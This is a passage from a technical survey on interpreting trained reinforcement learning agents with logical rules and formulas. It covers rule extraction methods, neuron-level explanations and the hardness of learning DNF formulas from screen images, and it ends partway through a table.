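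iFDD avoids some of this, because its sparse summary leaves few active features. In the surveillance task, at most 12 features contribute to the value of an action. But the summary also changes what the features mean. Once A AND B is a feature, the weight of A applies only when B is false, so the reader has to keep in mind every longer conjunction that contains A, much as in a decision list. By the end of training, the feature counts imply about 600 conjunctions in the surveillance task, each with a separate weight for each of the 27 joint actions of the drones.

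To see why the agent preferred one action to another without studying the full list, a reader can take the features active in that state and subtract their weights for the second-best action from their weights for the chosen one. This leaves at most 12 numbers in the surveillance task, where the largest ones explain most of the preference, and about 40 on average in the block task. These differences explain only a single choice, and the next state may involve different conjunctions. For a rule that covers many states, the reader needs a formula fitted directly to the agent's choices.

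## Describing an agent that is already trained

To describe a trained agent with formulas, one can treat its behaviour as labelled data:

1. Run the agent without further training and record each state and the action it takes there.
2. Translate the states into predicates.
3. For each action, label a state 1 if the agent took that action and 0 if it took another.
4. Learn a condition from these labels.
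5. Compare the condition's predictions with the agent's actions, preferably in episodes that step 4 did not use.

Any algorithm that learns from labelled examples can do step 4, and examples are easy to collect because the agent labels every state it visits. But the labels now record what the agent did, which may differ from what it should have done. If the toy agent often turns right in front of lava when it should turn left, a faithful condition for "turn right" has to include that mistake.

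The predicates limit fidelity. A network that receives the whole grid may act differently in states that have the same values for L, W, F and K. Suppose 100 recorded states share the same four values, and the agent turned left in 70 and right in 30, depending on where the goal was. Any condition over the four predicates then gets at least 30 of these states wrong. An observer can compute this limit before learning any conditions by counting how often the agent takes its most common action for each combination of values.

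### Rules for an agent that avoids lava

McCarthy and colleagues followed this procedure with agents from three training runs on their lava grids. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every action from the image. They tested each agent in 500 new grids. On average, the agents reached the goal in 97% of episodes and earned 1.83 out of a possible 1.9. In the remaining episodes, they stepped into lava or got stuck until they ran out of steps.

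McCarthy and colleagues ran the column-generation learner on the data from all 1,500 episodes. They used it in two stages because it can only make yes-or-no predictions and the agents had three actions. The first formula predicts whether the agent turns or goes forward, and the second predicts whether a turn is to the right or left. The table shows each conjunction in the two formulas and how often the agent did what that conjunction predicts.

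| Prediction | Conjunction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | Wall ahead | 58% |
| Right | Wall on the left | 88% |
| Right | Goal on the right | 100% |
| Right | Lava ahead AND lava ahead to the right | 85% |
| Right | Lava ahead AND left cell empty AND cell ahead to the right empty | 69% |

The first formula had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score of 62%, and the second had 84% and 83%. If both figures for the first formula refer to the same steps, with turning as the positive class, it correctly predicted a turn in about 16% of all steps. Turns then made up between 16% and 36% of the agent's steps, depending on how the errors divide into missed turns and false alarms. Always predicting "forward" would have been right in 64% to 84% of steps, so the first formula may have been no more accurate than this baseline. The low F1 score is a better warning, since always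 predicting "forward" would score 0. With the second formula included, the rules would predict the exact action in roughly 77% of steps.

The rule about walls is the weakest. It is right in 58% of the states it covers, so including it still removes more mistakes than it adds. But a reader who sees "wall ahead, so turn" will probably assume that the agent reliably turns, when in the other 42% of these states it tried to walk into the wall.

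It is odd that an agent with nearly perfect returns pushes against walls so often. The episodes in which an agent got stuck could explain it, because every step counts equally. As an invented example, suppose that the agents faced a wall twice in each of the 1,455 successful episodes and always turned. Only about 21 failed episodes, each with 100 steps of pushing against a wall, would then bring the agreement down to 58%. Differences between the three agents' habits could also explain it, because one set of rules describes all three. These explanations would call for different repairs, but a reader can't tell which is right because the paper has no breakdown by episode or by agent.

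The rule about lava is much more reliable, but its exceptions matter most when checking the agent for safety. In 1% of the states with lava ahead, the agent went forward, which ended the episode. The rule doesn't show what these states had in common, so a reader has to go back to the recordings to find out.

The two turning rules might still work well as constraints. McCarthy and colleagues propose feeding such rules back to the agent, either after training or while it learns, to block unsafe or wasteful actions, though they did not test this. For example, "Turn if there is a wall ahead" describes these agents poorly but would be a good constraint for them.

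The last rule in the table has 69% agreement, probably because some predicates are missing. When there is lava ahead and both sides are open, a sensible agent turns towards the goal. The network saw the whole grid, but the rules use only a block of cells that often does not contain the goal. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that a global summary can miss nuances of particular decisions, and that their method assumes someone can design suitable features by hand. They also mention no separate set of episodes for testing the rules, so accuracy on new episodes could be lower.

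### Accepting any equally good action

Some disagreements between the rules and the agent don't matter. If turning left and turning right are equally good in a state, the agent's choice between them is arbitrary, and a learner needs extra conditions in its rules to reproduce it.

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* deals with this by giving each state a set of acceptable actions as its label. The set contains every action whose probability under the trained policy is at least 90% of the highest one:

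$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \{a : \pi(a \mid s) \ge 0.9 \cdot \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\}$$

If the toy agent turns left with probability 0.48, right with 0.45 and goes forward with 0.07, the cutoff is 0.432 and both turns are acceptable. An extended version of CN2 then looks for conjunctions with a high value of

$$\frac{\hat E}{E}\left(\frac{\hat P}{\hat E} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

Here E is the number of states, and P is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable. Ê and P̂ are the same counts among the states the conjunction covers. The score combines coverage and accuracy. For example, if an action is acceptable in 50 of 100 states, and a rule for that action covers 40 states, 36 of which are ones where the action is acceptable, the rule scores 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16.

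The paper illustrates the effect on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and some mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. Standard CN2, which received one of the best actions at random for each cell, split the grid into several sectors. The extended version needed two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules lead through the mud, so a second phase added exceptions around it, bringing the list to seven rules.

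The main test was one level of a Mario game. The agent saw a 10 by 10 grid and chose among six actions. Each square had 24 possible contents, which gave 2,400 yes/no inputs. The first phase produced 10 rules from 50 recorded episodes. To keep the rules readable, the learner used only the upper right quarter of the grid and no negated conditions. One rule moves Mario right if one particular square contains a brick and another contains a red coin. Seven of the 10 rules choose "jump". Jumping was most often the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules earned poor returns when they controlled him.

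The second phase runs the network again and records each state in which the rules would have chosen a different action. CN2 then adds conditions to the rule responsible for each mistake, using these states and some that the rule got right. One of the resulting rules has seven conditions, most of them about empty squares or the absence of certain objects. Over 50 episodes, the returns of the refined rules largely overlapped with those of the network. A player that follows only the 10 general rules fails the level, but a reader can start with those rules and then look up the exceptions to each one.

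This may not generalise to every agent, because equal probabilities indicate equally good actions only for some training methods. The Mario agent was trained so that each probability estimates whether the action is the best, but other agents might give two actions similar probabilities just because they have learned little about either. The paper also describes the second phase as correcting mistakes that hurt performance, but the listed steps collect every disagreement, whether or not it reduces the reward. The final rules may therefore contain exceptions that don't affect performance.

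### Setting aside cases that don't fit

AI-Interpret simplifies the data differently. It looks for a short DNF over designer-supplied predicates that describes all the recorded demonstrations well enough. If it finds none, it searches on a simplified set. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, the 2020 paper that introduced it, describes the aim as finding a large subset of demonstrations that a simple and successful rule can describe accurately.

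The method came from research on how people plan. In a typical task, the participant sees a network of nodes that hide rewards and penalties, pays a small fee for each node they reveal, and then chooses a path. The policy to be described determines which node to reveal next and when to stop. According to *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, people easily understand the formulas when they are written as flowcharts in ordinary language, and the flowcharts can improve their planning. Few other methods for describing agents have evidence that people could use the descriptions.

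The same paper adapts the method to describe people instead of trained agents. The adapted method automatically found four strategies, and its descriptions of them were about as understandable as descriptions that researchers had written by hand. The four strategies covered half of the relevant cases. Researchers who went through the same data manually had needed 79 strategies to describe it.

Leaving out the cases that don't fit makes sense for teaching, since a learner benefits from a simple rule that works most of the time. But those cases may show the unusual behaviour that someone inspecting an agent for faults is looking for. The Mario method is safer for inspection because it keeps every state in the data and ignores differences between actions only when the network rates them as about equally good. With AI-Interpret, an inspector would also want a list of the demonstrations it set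 aside.

### Logic programs from execution traces

A Boolean formula needs a separate predicate for each object and distance, such as "good shelf one cell to the north" and "good shelf two cells to the north". Inductive logic programming learns rules with variables, so one rule can cover any distance up to a limit. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to describe agents at many points during training.

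Their learner, ILASP, receives one example per recorded step. Each example contains the facts that held in the state, the action the agent took, and the other available actions, which the rules should not produce in that state. ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples.

In one task, a car approaches a road junction with up to 14 other cars and can slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. The rules from the end of training choose the speed mainly by the distance to cars that are crossing, and the car accelerates only if no other car is in the way. In another, two agents carry shelves to delivery points in a warehouse with 32 shelves, two of which are ready for delivery at any time. For one of these agents, ILASP returned 10 rules, including:

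- Go forward if you carry nothing and a good shelf is at most one cell to the north.
- Turn right if you carry a good shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.
- Go forward if you carry a good shelf and another agent is at least zero cells to the east.

Veronese and colleagues consider the rules meaningful, and the first two seem to be. The third is harder to accept as a reason for going forward, and its distance condition is always met, since no distance is below zero. The predicates may also be incomplete, because none of them indicates which way the agent faces. If "north" is a compass direction, going forward brings the agent closer to the shelf only when it faces north.

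To judge the rules, the paper introduces an activation rate. For each action, it measures how often the rules produce that action in the states where the agent took it. If the agent turned left 50 times and the rules produce "left" in 20 of those states, the rate is 40%. In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules did not account for most of the agents' actions.

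The rate also ignores false alarms, where the rules produce an action that the agent doesn't take. If the rules produced "left" in 200 other states where the agent did something else, the rate would still be 40%. A useless set of rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. Readers therefore need a second number for how often the agent takes the action the rules produce.

Comparisons between actions are more informative than the overall rate. In the warehouse, the rate for loading a shelf rose substantially during training, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues' explanation is that loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace one right turn with three left turns. When they tested the same rules on recordings from larger and harder warehouses, the rate for loading stayed high while the others fell, especially in the larger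 warehouses. They suggest that the rules for loading are the best candidates for reuse.

They also measure how much two sets of rules differ in the actions they produce for the same state:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions both sets produce}}{\text{number of actions at least one set produces}}$$

In a game where two agents guard a location against a third, the rules describing the two guards differed almost as much from each other as from the rules describing their opponent. The paper attributes this to each guard covering a different place. But when rules miss a large share of an agent's actions, the difference may come from gaps in the rules rather than from the agents' behavior. Running both guards' networks on the same states and comparing their actions would be a more direct test of whether they behave differently.

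### Extraction to an executable program

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, also uses rules with variables but turns them into a program that can replace the network. The program is in Prolog, a language in which one writes logical rules and a general-purpose engine applies them. There are three stages:

1. Query the trained network in every state the agent can reach, and record its preferred action.
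2. Build an ordered list of rules. Each new rule has up to three literals and scores well if it covers many of the remaining states and is usually right in them, with more weight on the states the agent visits often.
3. Edit the list by adding, reordering or removing rules, and keep an edit only if the program's expected return increases.

The first test used a small two-room world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. This world has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute every policy's expected return exactly. The resulting programs look like plans a person might write. A typical one starts with "move in direction D if D leads to the goal". While the door is closed, no path leads to the goal, so this rule does not apply, and later rules send the agent to the key and then to the door.

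Most of the difficulty lies in evaluating the phrase "D leads to the goal". The program does this with a shortest-path search, which the designer wrote by hand and which takes walls and the locked door into account. The short list of rules therefore doesn't show how the network finds a route, and the network may do it quite differently. Some rules are also left over from the search that produced the list. The published example ends with two default rules, and the second can never apply because the first always does.

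The paper includes a bound on how much return the program can lose compared with the network:

$$J_N - J_P \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

J<sub>N</sub> is the expected return of the network when it always takes its preferred action, and J<sub>P</sub> is the expected return of the program. R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε is the discounted fraction of time the network spends in states where it and the program disagree. With R<sub>max</sub> = 0.99, γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 5%, the bound allows a loss of up to 990. This makes it useless here, because no policy in this world can earn more than 1.

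It is so high because it assumes that every disagreement is as costly as possible. The exact difference depends on what each one really costs:

$$J_N - J_P = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A(s)$$

The sum runs over the set D of states where the network and program disagree. d(s) is the share of discounted time the network spends in state s, and A(s) is how much the program would gain by taking the network's action there once and then returning to its own choices. Suppose the network spends 2% of its discounted time in D, and its action is better by 0.01 in each of those states. The loss is then 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02, while the first bound gives 396. The certificate in the paper is this sum with each A(s) replaced by its absolute value, so that gains and losses can't cancel.

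For 15 fully trained networks, the certificate and the actual difference in return were both typically 0.073. They match because none of the disagreements favoured the network, which also means the program earned the higher return. Computing the certificate requires knowing the whole environment and visiting all its states, and anyone who can do that can calculate both returns directly. The certificate is useful in practice because it shows which disagreements matter.

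All 15 programs from these networks had six rules and reached the best possible return of 0.812 without any edits. Another 15 networks had stopped training early. Programs from these typically earned about 0.60, and in 10 of 15 cases they did worse than the original network, which acts partly at random. After at most two edits, 14 of the 15 reached the best possible return and the last came within 0.002 of it. (The abstract claims the optimum for every seed, but the results section has 14 of these 15.)

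Editing the program in this way makes it a better policy but a less accurate description of the network. The edited programs agreed with the undertrained networks in only about 71% of steps. A reader who used such a program to understand the network would overestimate how well the network performs.

### When the predicates matter more than the rules

A second test in the same paper shows how much the choice of predicates matters. Garrido-Merchán extracted rules from networks trained on a similar key-and-door task in an 8-by-8 grid and ran the rules in grids of other sizes. The test compared these rules with decision trees from CART, a standard tree learner, and VIPER, an imitation method. Some trees used the same predicates as the rules, such as "facing the key", and others used the row and column of each object.

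| Method | Median size | Return, 6 × 6 | Return, 8 × 8 | Return, 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 12,038 weights | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART, same predicates | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, same predicates | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

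The choice between a list of rules and a tree hardly mattered when the predicates were good. Trees that used coordinates instead were more than 20 times as large and failed completely on other grids, because "column 5 or higher" means something different on a grid of another size. The rules agreed with the network in about 91% of states and the trees with the same predicates in about 99%, but both transferred equally well.

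On tasks with only numerical inputs, such as angles and speeds, the rules have no objects to refer to, so the predicates become thresholds. The thresholds divide each input into intervals, and more intervals allow finer rules. In the next table, the coarse rules use two intervals per input and the fine rules use 12. Garrido-Merchán collected data for these rules with DAgger, a procedure that runs the current rules, records what the network would do in the states they reach, adds these examples to the data, and learns new rules.

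| Task | Inputs | Network's return | Coarse rules: number / return | Fine rules: number / return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 489.8 | 9 / about 210 | about 120 / 479.6 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 6 | −84.3 | about 12 / −87.2 | about 85 / −84.7 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 221 | about 20 / −201 | about 300 / 155 |

Only Acrobot has a description that is both short and good. The nine rules for CartPole agree with the network in about 90% of states but lose more than half of its return, so high fidelity may not preserve performance. For LunarLander, even 300 rules are far from enough.

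On CartPole, trees outscored the rule lists by 76 to 79 points on average. The rule lists beat a set of rules modelled on the Mario method by 59 points, which the paper presents as an improvement over the closest earlier work. However, the rules in that set are unordered and vote on the action, whereas the original method returns an ordered list and refines it, so the result is only weak evidence of how the rule lists compare with the original method.

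### Slanted boundaries and continuous actions

Thresholds on single inputs are a poor fit for many control tasks. If an agent brakes whenever its position plus its speed exceeds a limit, the boundary between braking and not braking is a slanted line. Rules with separate thresholds for position and speed can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each step needs its own rule. The agents described so far also chose from a short list of actions, while many controllers output a number, such as how hard to accelerate.

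Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *ORCAID*. In their rules, each literal compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and the result of a rule is a formula for the action. A made-up rule for a car that has to climb out of a valley would be "if 0.3 × position + 0.9 × speed is at most 0.5, accelerate by 0.2 + 0.7 × speed".

ORCAID first runs the agent and clusters the visited states, so that states near the start, which occur in every episode, don't dominate. It then picks cluster centres at random, adds a little noise to their numerical inputs, and queries the network for its action in each resulting state. The noise extends the sample to states close to the agent's usual path, where a slightly inaccurate copy of the agent is likely to end up.

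From these examples, ORCAID grows a decision tree. At each branch, it looks for a slanted boundary that splits the N examples into two parts, A and B, such that a linear formula fits the actions well in each part. For a single action value, it minimises

$$\frac{|A|}{N}\,\text{MSE}_A + \frac{|B|}{N}\,\text{MSE}_B$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the best linear formula in that part. The search tries many random boundaries in parallel and improves the best one if its error is still too large. Afterwards, ORCAID removes inputs that contribute little to the formulas and merges neighbouring regions with similar ones. A merged region is an OR of ANDs of inequalities, so its condition is still a DNF, although each literal may now involve several inputs. The whole procedure sits inside a DAgger loop.

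Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks. They report that its rules matched the original policies more closely, performed better on the tasks and had fewer parameters than those of earlier methods. They also used the rules to improve the original agents. The method only links the current state to the action, so it doesn't explain behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

Whether people can read such rules is less certain. The paper measures readability by counting parameters and having a language model judge the rules. A sum of position and speed may have a physical meaning, but a reader has to work out what a weighted sum of six unrelated inputs stands for, as with the value functions that have many features. One slanted rule can replace many simple ones, though each simple rule is easier to check.

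### Formulas for single neurons

All these methods describe what an agent does, but not how its network reaches its decisions. A formula can also describe part of the network. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced compositional explanation, which searches for the logical formula that best matches the activity of a single neuron.

The observer records the neuron's output in many states and counts it as active when the output exceeds a threshold. This turns the neuron into a yes/no label. The score of a formula is its overlap with that label:

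$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{states where the neuron is active and the formula is true}}{\text{states where at least one of these holds}}$$

Suppose a neuron in the toy agent is active in 100 of 1,000 states. L is true in 150 states, including 90 of those 100, so its overlap with the neuron is 90/160 = 0.56. L AND F is true in 95 states, including 85 of the 100, so its overlap is 85/110 = 0.77. Ordinary accuracy would be a bad score here because a formula that is never true would be right in 90% of states, even though its overlap is 0.

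The beam search works like the inner loop of CN2, but it can also join predicates with OR, up to a maximum length. One search can therefore produce a complete formula, not just a single conjunction.

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) applied this method to reinforcement learning agents. They kept the 10 best formulas at each stage, allowed at most five predicates per formula, and used 10,000 recorded states. For an agent that plays Blackjack, the neurons they show have overlaps between 0.60 and 0.92.

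Formulas at the top of this range match their neurons much better than those at the bottom. If a neuron is active in 100 states and a formula is true in 100, an overlap of 0.92 means that they share 96 of them. At 0.60 they share only 75, so the formula is false in a quarter of the states where the neuron is active, and the neuron is inactive in a quarter of the states where the formula is true. A reader who took a formula with an overlap of 0.60 as the neuron's meaning would often be wrong. The neurons shown may also match their formulas better than average.

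A good match is fairly easy to find in blackjack. In the standard version for such experiments, the agent sees only its hand total, the dealer's visible card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. There are at most 360 different situations, so 10,000 recorded states contain many repeats. Many neurons will become more active as the total rises, and a formula with a few thresholds on the total can describe any of these neurons quite well.

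A high overlap also doesn't show that the neuron affects the agent's decision, because the later layers may not use its output. As evidence that the neurons matter, Jiang, Huang and Zuo changed the agent's input, for example from a hand of 20 to a hand of 14, and looked at how the neuron and the action responded. But players want to get close to 21 without going over, so a sensible player stops at 20 and usually takes another card at 14. Any competent agent would therefore change its action, whatever this neuron does. The new hand also changes the activity of every other neuron that depends on the total, and any of these could have caused the change in action.

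A better test leaves the hand at 20 and changes only the neuron, setting its output to the value it typically has when the formula is false. If the agent now takes another card, the neuron contributes to the decision to stop. If the action doesn't change, the formula may still describe the neuron correctly, but either it doesn't explain the action or other neurons carry the same information. Carefully chosen inputs can also show whether the neuron follows the formula or the agent's choice. For a neuron whose formula is "the total is at least 19", changing the total from 20 to 18 makes the formula false while the best action usually stays the same.

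## Why high-dimensional inputs defeat direct learning

A designer or simulator gave nearly all the learners so far predicates with a clear meaning, such as "lava ahead" or "the total is at least 19". But many agents receive only raw screen images. If each pixel is either on or off, a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size for agents that play Atari video games, gives the same learners n = 7,056 predicates of the form "this pixel is on".

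High-dimensional inputs create three difficulties that people often conflate. The learner may need more examples than anyone can collect, it may need more computation than is available, or it may find a correct formula that readers can't interpret because the inputs have no meaning of their own. The number of examples is the smallest of these problems.

### How many screens a learner needs

There are 2<sup>7,056</sup> possible screens, a number with 2,125 digits, but the sample bound for a single conjunction grows only in proportion to n. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 77,500 examples. A game running at 60 frames per second produces that many in 22 minutes. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so sampling one frame every ten seconds would be safer, which requires about nine days of game time. Emulators run much faster than the original console, so collecting these frames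 is practical if the labels come from the simulator's code. A person labelling one screen every two seconds would need 43 hours.

If the right condition mentions only a few pixels, far fewer examples can be enough. There are at most 14,113<sup>5</sup> conjunctions of up to five literals, because each of the five places can hold one of 14,112 literals or stay empty. The same bound then gives about 510 examples, but it applies only to a learner that returns such a short conjunction. Valiant's elimination method returns the longest conjunction that fits, so after 510 examples the result may still include every pixel that happened to have the same value in all the positive examples.

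### Winnow

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) presents Winnow, an algorithm for this situation. Its performance is measured by the number of mistakes it makes instead of the number of examples it needs. The learner sees a screen, predicts the label, and then finds out whether it was right.

Suppose the screen contains three warning lamps, each one pixel in size, and the concept is "at least one lamp is on". Winnow gives every pixel a weight of 1 and sets a threshold of n/2 = 3,528. It predicts 1 if the weights of the pixels that are on add up to more than the threshold. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

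- If it predicted 0 and the label is 1, it doubles the weight of every pixel that is on.
- If it predicted 1 and the label is 0, it sets the weight of every pixel that is on to 0.

A lamp's weight never becomes 0, because the label is 1 whenever the lamp is on. Each doubling mistake doubles the weight of at least one lamp. A weight above the threshold is enough to make the prediction 1, so no weight exceeds n, and each of the k lamps can double at most log<sub>2</sub> n times. There are therefore at most k log<sub>2</sub> n doubling mistakes.

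The total weight limits the other kind of mistake. It starts at n, which is twice the threshold. A doubling adds at most one threshold's worth of weight, and a reset to 0 removes at least that much. There can therefore be at most two more resets than doublings, and the total number of mistakes is at most

$$2k\log_2 n + 2$$

For three lamps on this screen, that is 78 mistakes. A screen with four times as many pixels would raise the limit by only 12. By comparison, a learner that starts with all 7,056 pixels joined by OR and deletes those that are on in negative examples can make 7,053 mistakes, because each mistake may delete only one pixel. Littlestone proves that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 33 mistakes here, so Winnow is within a factor of about 2.4 of the best possible. The number of mistakes made by the perceptron, an older method that adds to the weights instead of multiplying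 them, seems to grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

This guarantee suits agents because it holds for any sequence of screens, including one where each screen resembles the last. But it doesn't limit how late the mistakes can come. An agent may spend a long time in one room without making mistakes, then make many in the next.

A single mislabelled screen can permanently set a lamp's weight to 0, because doubling 0 gives 0. A second version, Winnow2, divides the weights instead, so later doubling can restore them. It can also learn conditions such as "at least two of these five pixels are on".

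Winnow learns a list of 7,056 weights, not a formula. If an irrelevant pixel is on exactly when a lamp is on, the two always have the same weight. The predictions are still right, but a reader can't tell which of the two pixels matters.

### The number of candidate terms

A single conjunction or a simple OR of pixels is cheap to learn, since the learner goes through 7,056 pixels per example. The cost rises steeply once the condition is an OR of conjunctions. Valiant's method for k-DNF starts from a list of all terms with at most k literals:

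| Predicates | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (toy agent) | 8 | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 82,240 | 1.5 million |
| 7,056 (screen) | 14,112 | 99.6 million | 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

For k = 3, storing one bit per term takes 59 gigabytes. About 59 billion of these terms are true on every screen, so a computer that handles a billion terms per second needs about a minute to process each negative example. Kaelbling's k-DNF learner, which learns from reward, would need 1.9 trillion counts. Even iFDD, which considers only pairs of active features, would update 25 million pairs at every step if "on" and "off" each counted as a feature.

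The 3-DNF example also shows that the number of examples and the amount of computation are different problems. If the formula may contain any number of terms, the sample bound gives about 3.2 trillion examples in the worst case. If all pixels were independent coin flips, a few hundred negative examples would delete nearly all the wrong terms, but on real screens many pixels always change together or never change. If the formula may have at most three terms, the bound drops to about 840. That many labelled screens are enough to identify a good formula, but a computer still has to find it among some 10<sup>34</sup> candidates.

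Winnow has the same limitation. Littlestone applies it to k-DNF by treating each short term as an input. With 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> inputs and a target of three terms, it makes at most 234 mistakes. But each prediction requires adding up the weights of 59 billion terms.

### If the answer has to be a short DNF

Whether an algorithm can find the few right terms without listing all the others depends on what form the answer may take.

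Returning the short DNF a reader would want is hard in general. Pitt and Valiant proved this assuming that NP ≠ RP, a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP that also covers randomized algorithms. Servedio explains the argument for formulas with three terms, which starts from the well-known hard problem of colouring a set of points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour.

To turn the puzzle into a learning problem, let each point be a pixel. For each point, create a positive example in which only that pixel is off. For each link, create a negative example in which only the two linked pixels are off. A DNF with three terms fits these examples exactly when the puzzle has a solution:

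- Given a valid colouring, make one term per colour. The red term requires every pixel that isn't red to be on. If only one red pixel is off, the red term is true, as it should be. If two linked pixels are off, they have different colours, so every term requires at least one of them to be on, and all three terms are false.
- Given a DNF that fits, colour each point according to a term that is true in its positive example. If two linked points had the same colour, their shared term could not depend on either pixel. It would then also be true when both are off, which contradicts the negative example.

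An efficient learner that always returned a three-term DNF could therefore solve the colouring puzzle efficiently, which nobody expects to be possible.

Allowing a few extra terms doesn't help. Pitt and Valiant also showed that for k ≥ 4, no efficient algorithm can learn every k-term DNF if its answer may have at most 2k − 3 terms (17 terms when k = 10). According to Servedio, later work showed that if the target has just two terms and the answer may have up to 100, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even 51% accuracy, again assuming that NP ≠ RP.

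### If any accurate prediction will do

A learner may instead be allowed to return any program, even an unreadable one. If the target has a constant number of terms k, such a learner can return an AND of ORs in time n<sup>O(k)</sup>, and Servedio notes that nobody has found a faster method since 1984. For the screen with k = 3, this method starts with 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> candidate ORs of up to three literals, the same number of candidates as before.

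For DNFs with many terms, the fastest known algorithm is one that Servedio developed with Adam Klivans. They proved that every DNF with s terms gives the same output as a polynomial with a threshold, and that the polynomial's degree is at most of order n<sup>1/3</sup> log s. The learner treats every product of that many pixels as an input and then finds weights by linear programming. Since pixels are 0 or 1, a product of pixels is a conjunction, so this is feature expansion again, with longer terms. The running time is

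$$2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/3}\log s)}$$

where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors. This is far better than going through all 2<sup>n</sup> screens, but it is of no practical use here. For s = 10, if one ignores constants, the degree is about 64, and the number of products has more than 150 digits.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, gave evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning DNFs. Their result depends on an assumption about K-SAT formulas. A K-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of K literals, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. A formula with enough randomly chosen clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable, but proving this for a particular formula seems hard. An algorithm refutes random K-SAT if it returns "unsatisfiable" for nearly all random formulas and never does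 so for a satisfiable one.

Refutation gets easier as the number of clauses grows. The best algorithms that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz cite need on the order of n<sup>K/2</sup> clauses. They assume that the necessary power of n grows without bound as K increases. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n, or even do slightly better than guessing on all of them, whatever form its answer takes.

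The proof turns each clause into a labelled example. If the K-SAT formula is satisfiable, some DNF fits all the examples, so a good learner would predict them well. If the formula is random, the labels have no pattern a short program could capture, so the learner would fail. One could then refute random formulas by running the learner and checking its accuracy.

This result is only as trustworthy as its assumption. An earlier paper that used the same approach relied on a broader assumption, which other researchers soon proved false. The K-SAT assumption is more standard and has not been disproved. Servedio reports that Daniely and Vardi (2021), under a slightly different assumption, extended the result to any number of terms that grows with n, however slowly.

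These theorems concern the worst case as n grows. If their assumptions hold, no efficient method is guaranteed to learn every DNF under every distribution of screens. The theorems don't show that a particular 13-term condition in a particular game is hard to learn.

Labeling errors can make even a single conjunction hard to learn. Suppose a conjunction fits 99% of the examples and the other 1% can be wrong in any pattern. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a conjunction that fits even 51%. However, if each label is wrong at random with the same probability, efficient algorithms can learn conjunctions at any error rate below one half. An agent's systematic mistakes, such as always going the wrong way in one room, are not random in this sense.

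### Finding the few pixels that matter

Part of the difficulty is finding which pixels matter. Suppose the label depends in some unknown way on only k of the n = 7,056 pixels. The obvious method is to try every set of k pixels. When all screens are equally likely, the fastest algorithm Servedio lists takes time on the order of n<sup>0.6k</sup>. For arbitrary distributions over screens, no known method is faster than trying every set.

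| Relevant pixels | Sets to try | n<sup>0.6k</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 8.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 10 | 8.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The last column ignores constant factors. The search is much easier for some conditions. If the label is the AND of three pixels and all screens are equally likely, each of these pixels is on more often in positive examples than in negative ones, so the learner can find them one at a time. The search is hard when no pixel gives any information about the label by itself, and the G algorithm and iFDD+ also fail in these cases.

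The search becomes easy if the learner can make membership queries, which means choosing a screen and asking for its label. The learner starts with two screens that have different labels. It makes a third by copying the first and changing half of the pixels where the two differ to their values in the second, then asks for the third screen's label. That label must differ from the label of one of the first two screens, and the third screen differs from that one in only half as many pixels. The learner repeats the step with this new pair. After at most 13 queries, the two screens differ in only one pixel, which must be relevant.

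An observer describing a trained network can make queries like this, because the network returns an action for any image. But the images halfway between two screens are mixtures that would never appear in a game. The pixel the search finds may control how the agent responds to these mixtures and have little to do with how it plays.

### Which kinds of formula remain learnable

The table lists the main positive results from Servedio's survey. "Polynomial" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the quantities named.

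| Formula | What the learner gets | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| k-DNF or k-decision list | Examples | n<sup>O(k)</sup> |
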